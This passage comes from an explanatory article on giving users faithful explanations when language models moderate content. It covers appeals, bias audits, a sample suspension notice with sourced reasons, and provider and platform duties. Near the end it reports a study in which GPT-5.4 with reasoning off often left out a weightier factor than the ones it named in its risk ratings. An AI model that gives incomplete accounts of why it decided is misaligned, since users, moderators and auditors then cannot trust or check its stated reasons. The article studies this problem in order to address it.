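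A fixed template with blanks for the rules and dates is safer. If the forum wants a model to translate the notice or make it friendlier, a program should then check that every rule, date and quotation is still there.

### Appeals and outside audits

None of these methods can supply a fact that the forum never had. The user might explain in an appeal that the phone number belongs to a shop that advertises it, so it isn't private and Rule 7 doesn't apply. A moderator can check that in a minute, but the forum couldn't have learned it by rerunning its model.

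In July 2026, the EFF published eight recommendations on automated moderation, including that human moderators should promptly decide appeals and let users provide context. The EFF also wants companies to disclose when and how they use automation, audit their systems regularly for bias, and audit outside vendors against the same principles. Two of the recommendations are that policymakers should avoid requiring automated moderation and avoid dictating platforms' design choices to favour particular speech. None of the eight covers testing whether companies' explanations are faithful.

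The moderator handling an appeal should read the post and the user's reply before reading the model's rationale. In the German reporting experiment, people who saw a single bad suggestion chose the right legal provision less than half the time. The moderator can then open the decision record and check whether the rationale mentions anything they missed.

Auditors can find faults that don't show in any single case. With LEDGER's playbook, the share of non-hateful posts about protected groups that the model wrongly called hate speech fell from 41% to 17%. But in Badhe and Tiwari's breakdown by group, the share fell only from 82% to 64% for posts that mentioned Jewish people. With just 11 such posts, the exact figures mean little, but a gap that large would justify a closer look.

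The EFF wants audits to pay particular attention to conflict zones and to languages with little training data. It cites leaked documents showing that Meta's tools for detecting terrorist content wrongly deleted nonviolent Arabic content 77% of the time. On the forum, an auditor could swap "Northside" and "Southside" in a few hundred logged posts and compare the verdicts. The forum would have to log some of the posts it left up so that the auditor could see which violations it had missed.

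### The finished notice

With all this in place, the forum could send the Northside user the following notice. The right-hand column shows where each part comes from:

| What the notice says | Source |
|---|---|
| We have removed your post and suspended your account for two weeks. | Record |
| Software found the post, judged it and suspended your account. No person looked at it first. | Record |
| We removed the post because our language model found that "They breed like rats" breaks Rule 4, which forbids comparing people to animals. | Model, with the quotation checked by a program |
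| The phone number in your last sentence also breaks Rule 7, which forbids publishing private numbers. We found this after removing the post. | Model, in a separate check |
| We ran the model on your post 100 more times. It found a Rule 4 violation 83 times, but only 6 times without "They breed like rats". | Test |
| This was your third violation in 90 days. The others were 80 and 12 days ago, and you can read both decisions here. | Record |
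| If you post this again, leave out both the comparison and the number. When your account reopens, two violations will still count, and one more will suspend it again. | Computed from the rules |
| You can appeal against this decision or either of the earlier ones. A moderator will read your appeal and reply with reasons. | Standard text |

The notice separates the cause from the justification. The forum removed the post under Rule 4, and implying that Rule 7 played a part at the time would be misleading. But the user needs to know about Rule 7 to avoid a second suspension. The notice also omits the phone number, since repeating it would publish it again.

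Some users will misread the test result as an 83% chance that they broke the rule. The result measures only how consistently the model reaches its verdict, and a model can be consistently wrong. The forum might do better to put the result behind a link or save it for the reply to an appeal, which would also shorten a notice that some people won't read to the end. Cutting the list of reasons would be riskier. US credit regulations advise that more than four reasons are unlikely to help a rejected applicant, but Arunkumar points out that a notice following this advice can still leave out a reason the person needs.

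Platforms often object that detailed reasons help people get around the rules. This is a good argument for leaving out the filter's score and threshold, because a spammer who knew both could reword a post until it scored just below the threshold. Users don't need those numbers to appeal, and moderators and auditors can find them in the record. The rule and the quoted words reveal much less, since the rules are public and the user wrote the words. Spammers could still learn a little from every notice, so the forum might send obvious spammers a shorter one. It should log each time it does this, so auditors can check whether ordinary users are getting the short version too.

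### What the provider and the platform each have to do

The platform has to keep the records, write the notices and handle the appeals, because the provider doesn't know the thresholds, the user's history or the outcome. A platform that uses a hosted model can't test old cases unless the provider gives every version of the model a fixed name and keeps old versions available for as long as users can appeal. A platform that runs gpt-oss-safeguard on its own server can keep a copy of the model.

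The provider should also let the platform see the provider's logs of the platform's own requests. For outside audits, Ojewale and colleagues suggest that the provider publish a signed reference with a few harmless details, such as the model version and a hash. The auditor can then confirm that the platform's record and the provider's log describe the same model, without reading either company's confidential data.

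Finally, providers should publish tests of how well their models' explanations match their behaviour, with separate results for each version and setting. In 25% of its risk ratings in the BNY study, GPT-5.4 with reasoning turned off left out a factor with a higher sufficiency score than one it named. The rate was 3% at high reasoning effort, so a single figure for GPT-5.4 would be wrong for most customers.

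The platform would still have to repeat the tests with its own rules, and again whenever it changed models. The playbook Badhe and Tiwari developed with Gemini improved two other models, but one gained more than twice as much as the other.

A small forum can use existing open-source tools for some of this. Osprey logs part of the information a decision record should contain. Moderators can review cases in ROOST's *Coop*, which also shows what share of a platform's actions are automated. The forum still needs someone to read the appeals.
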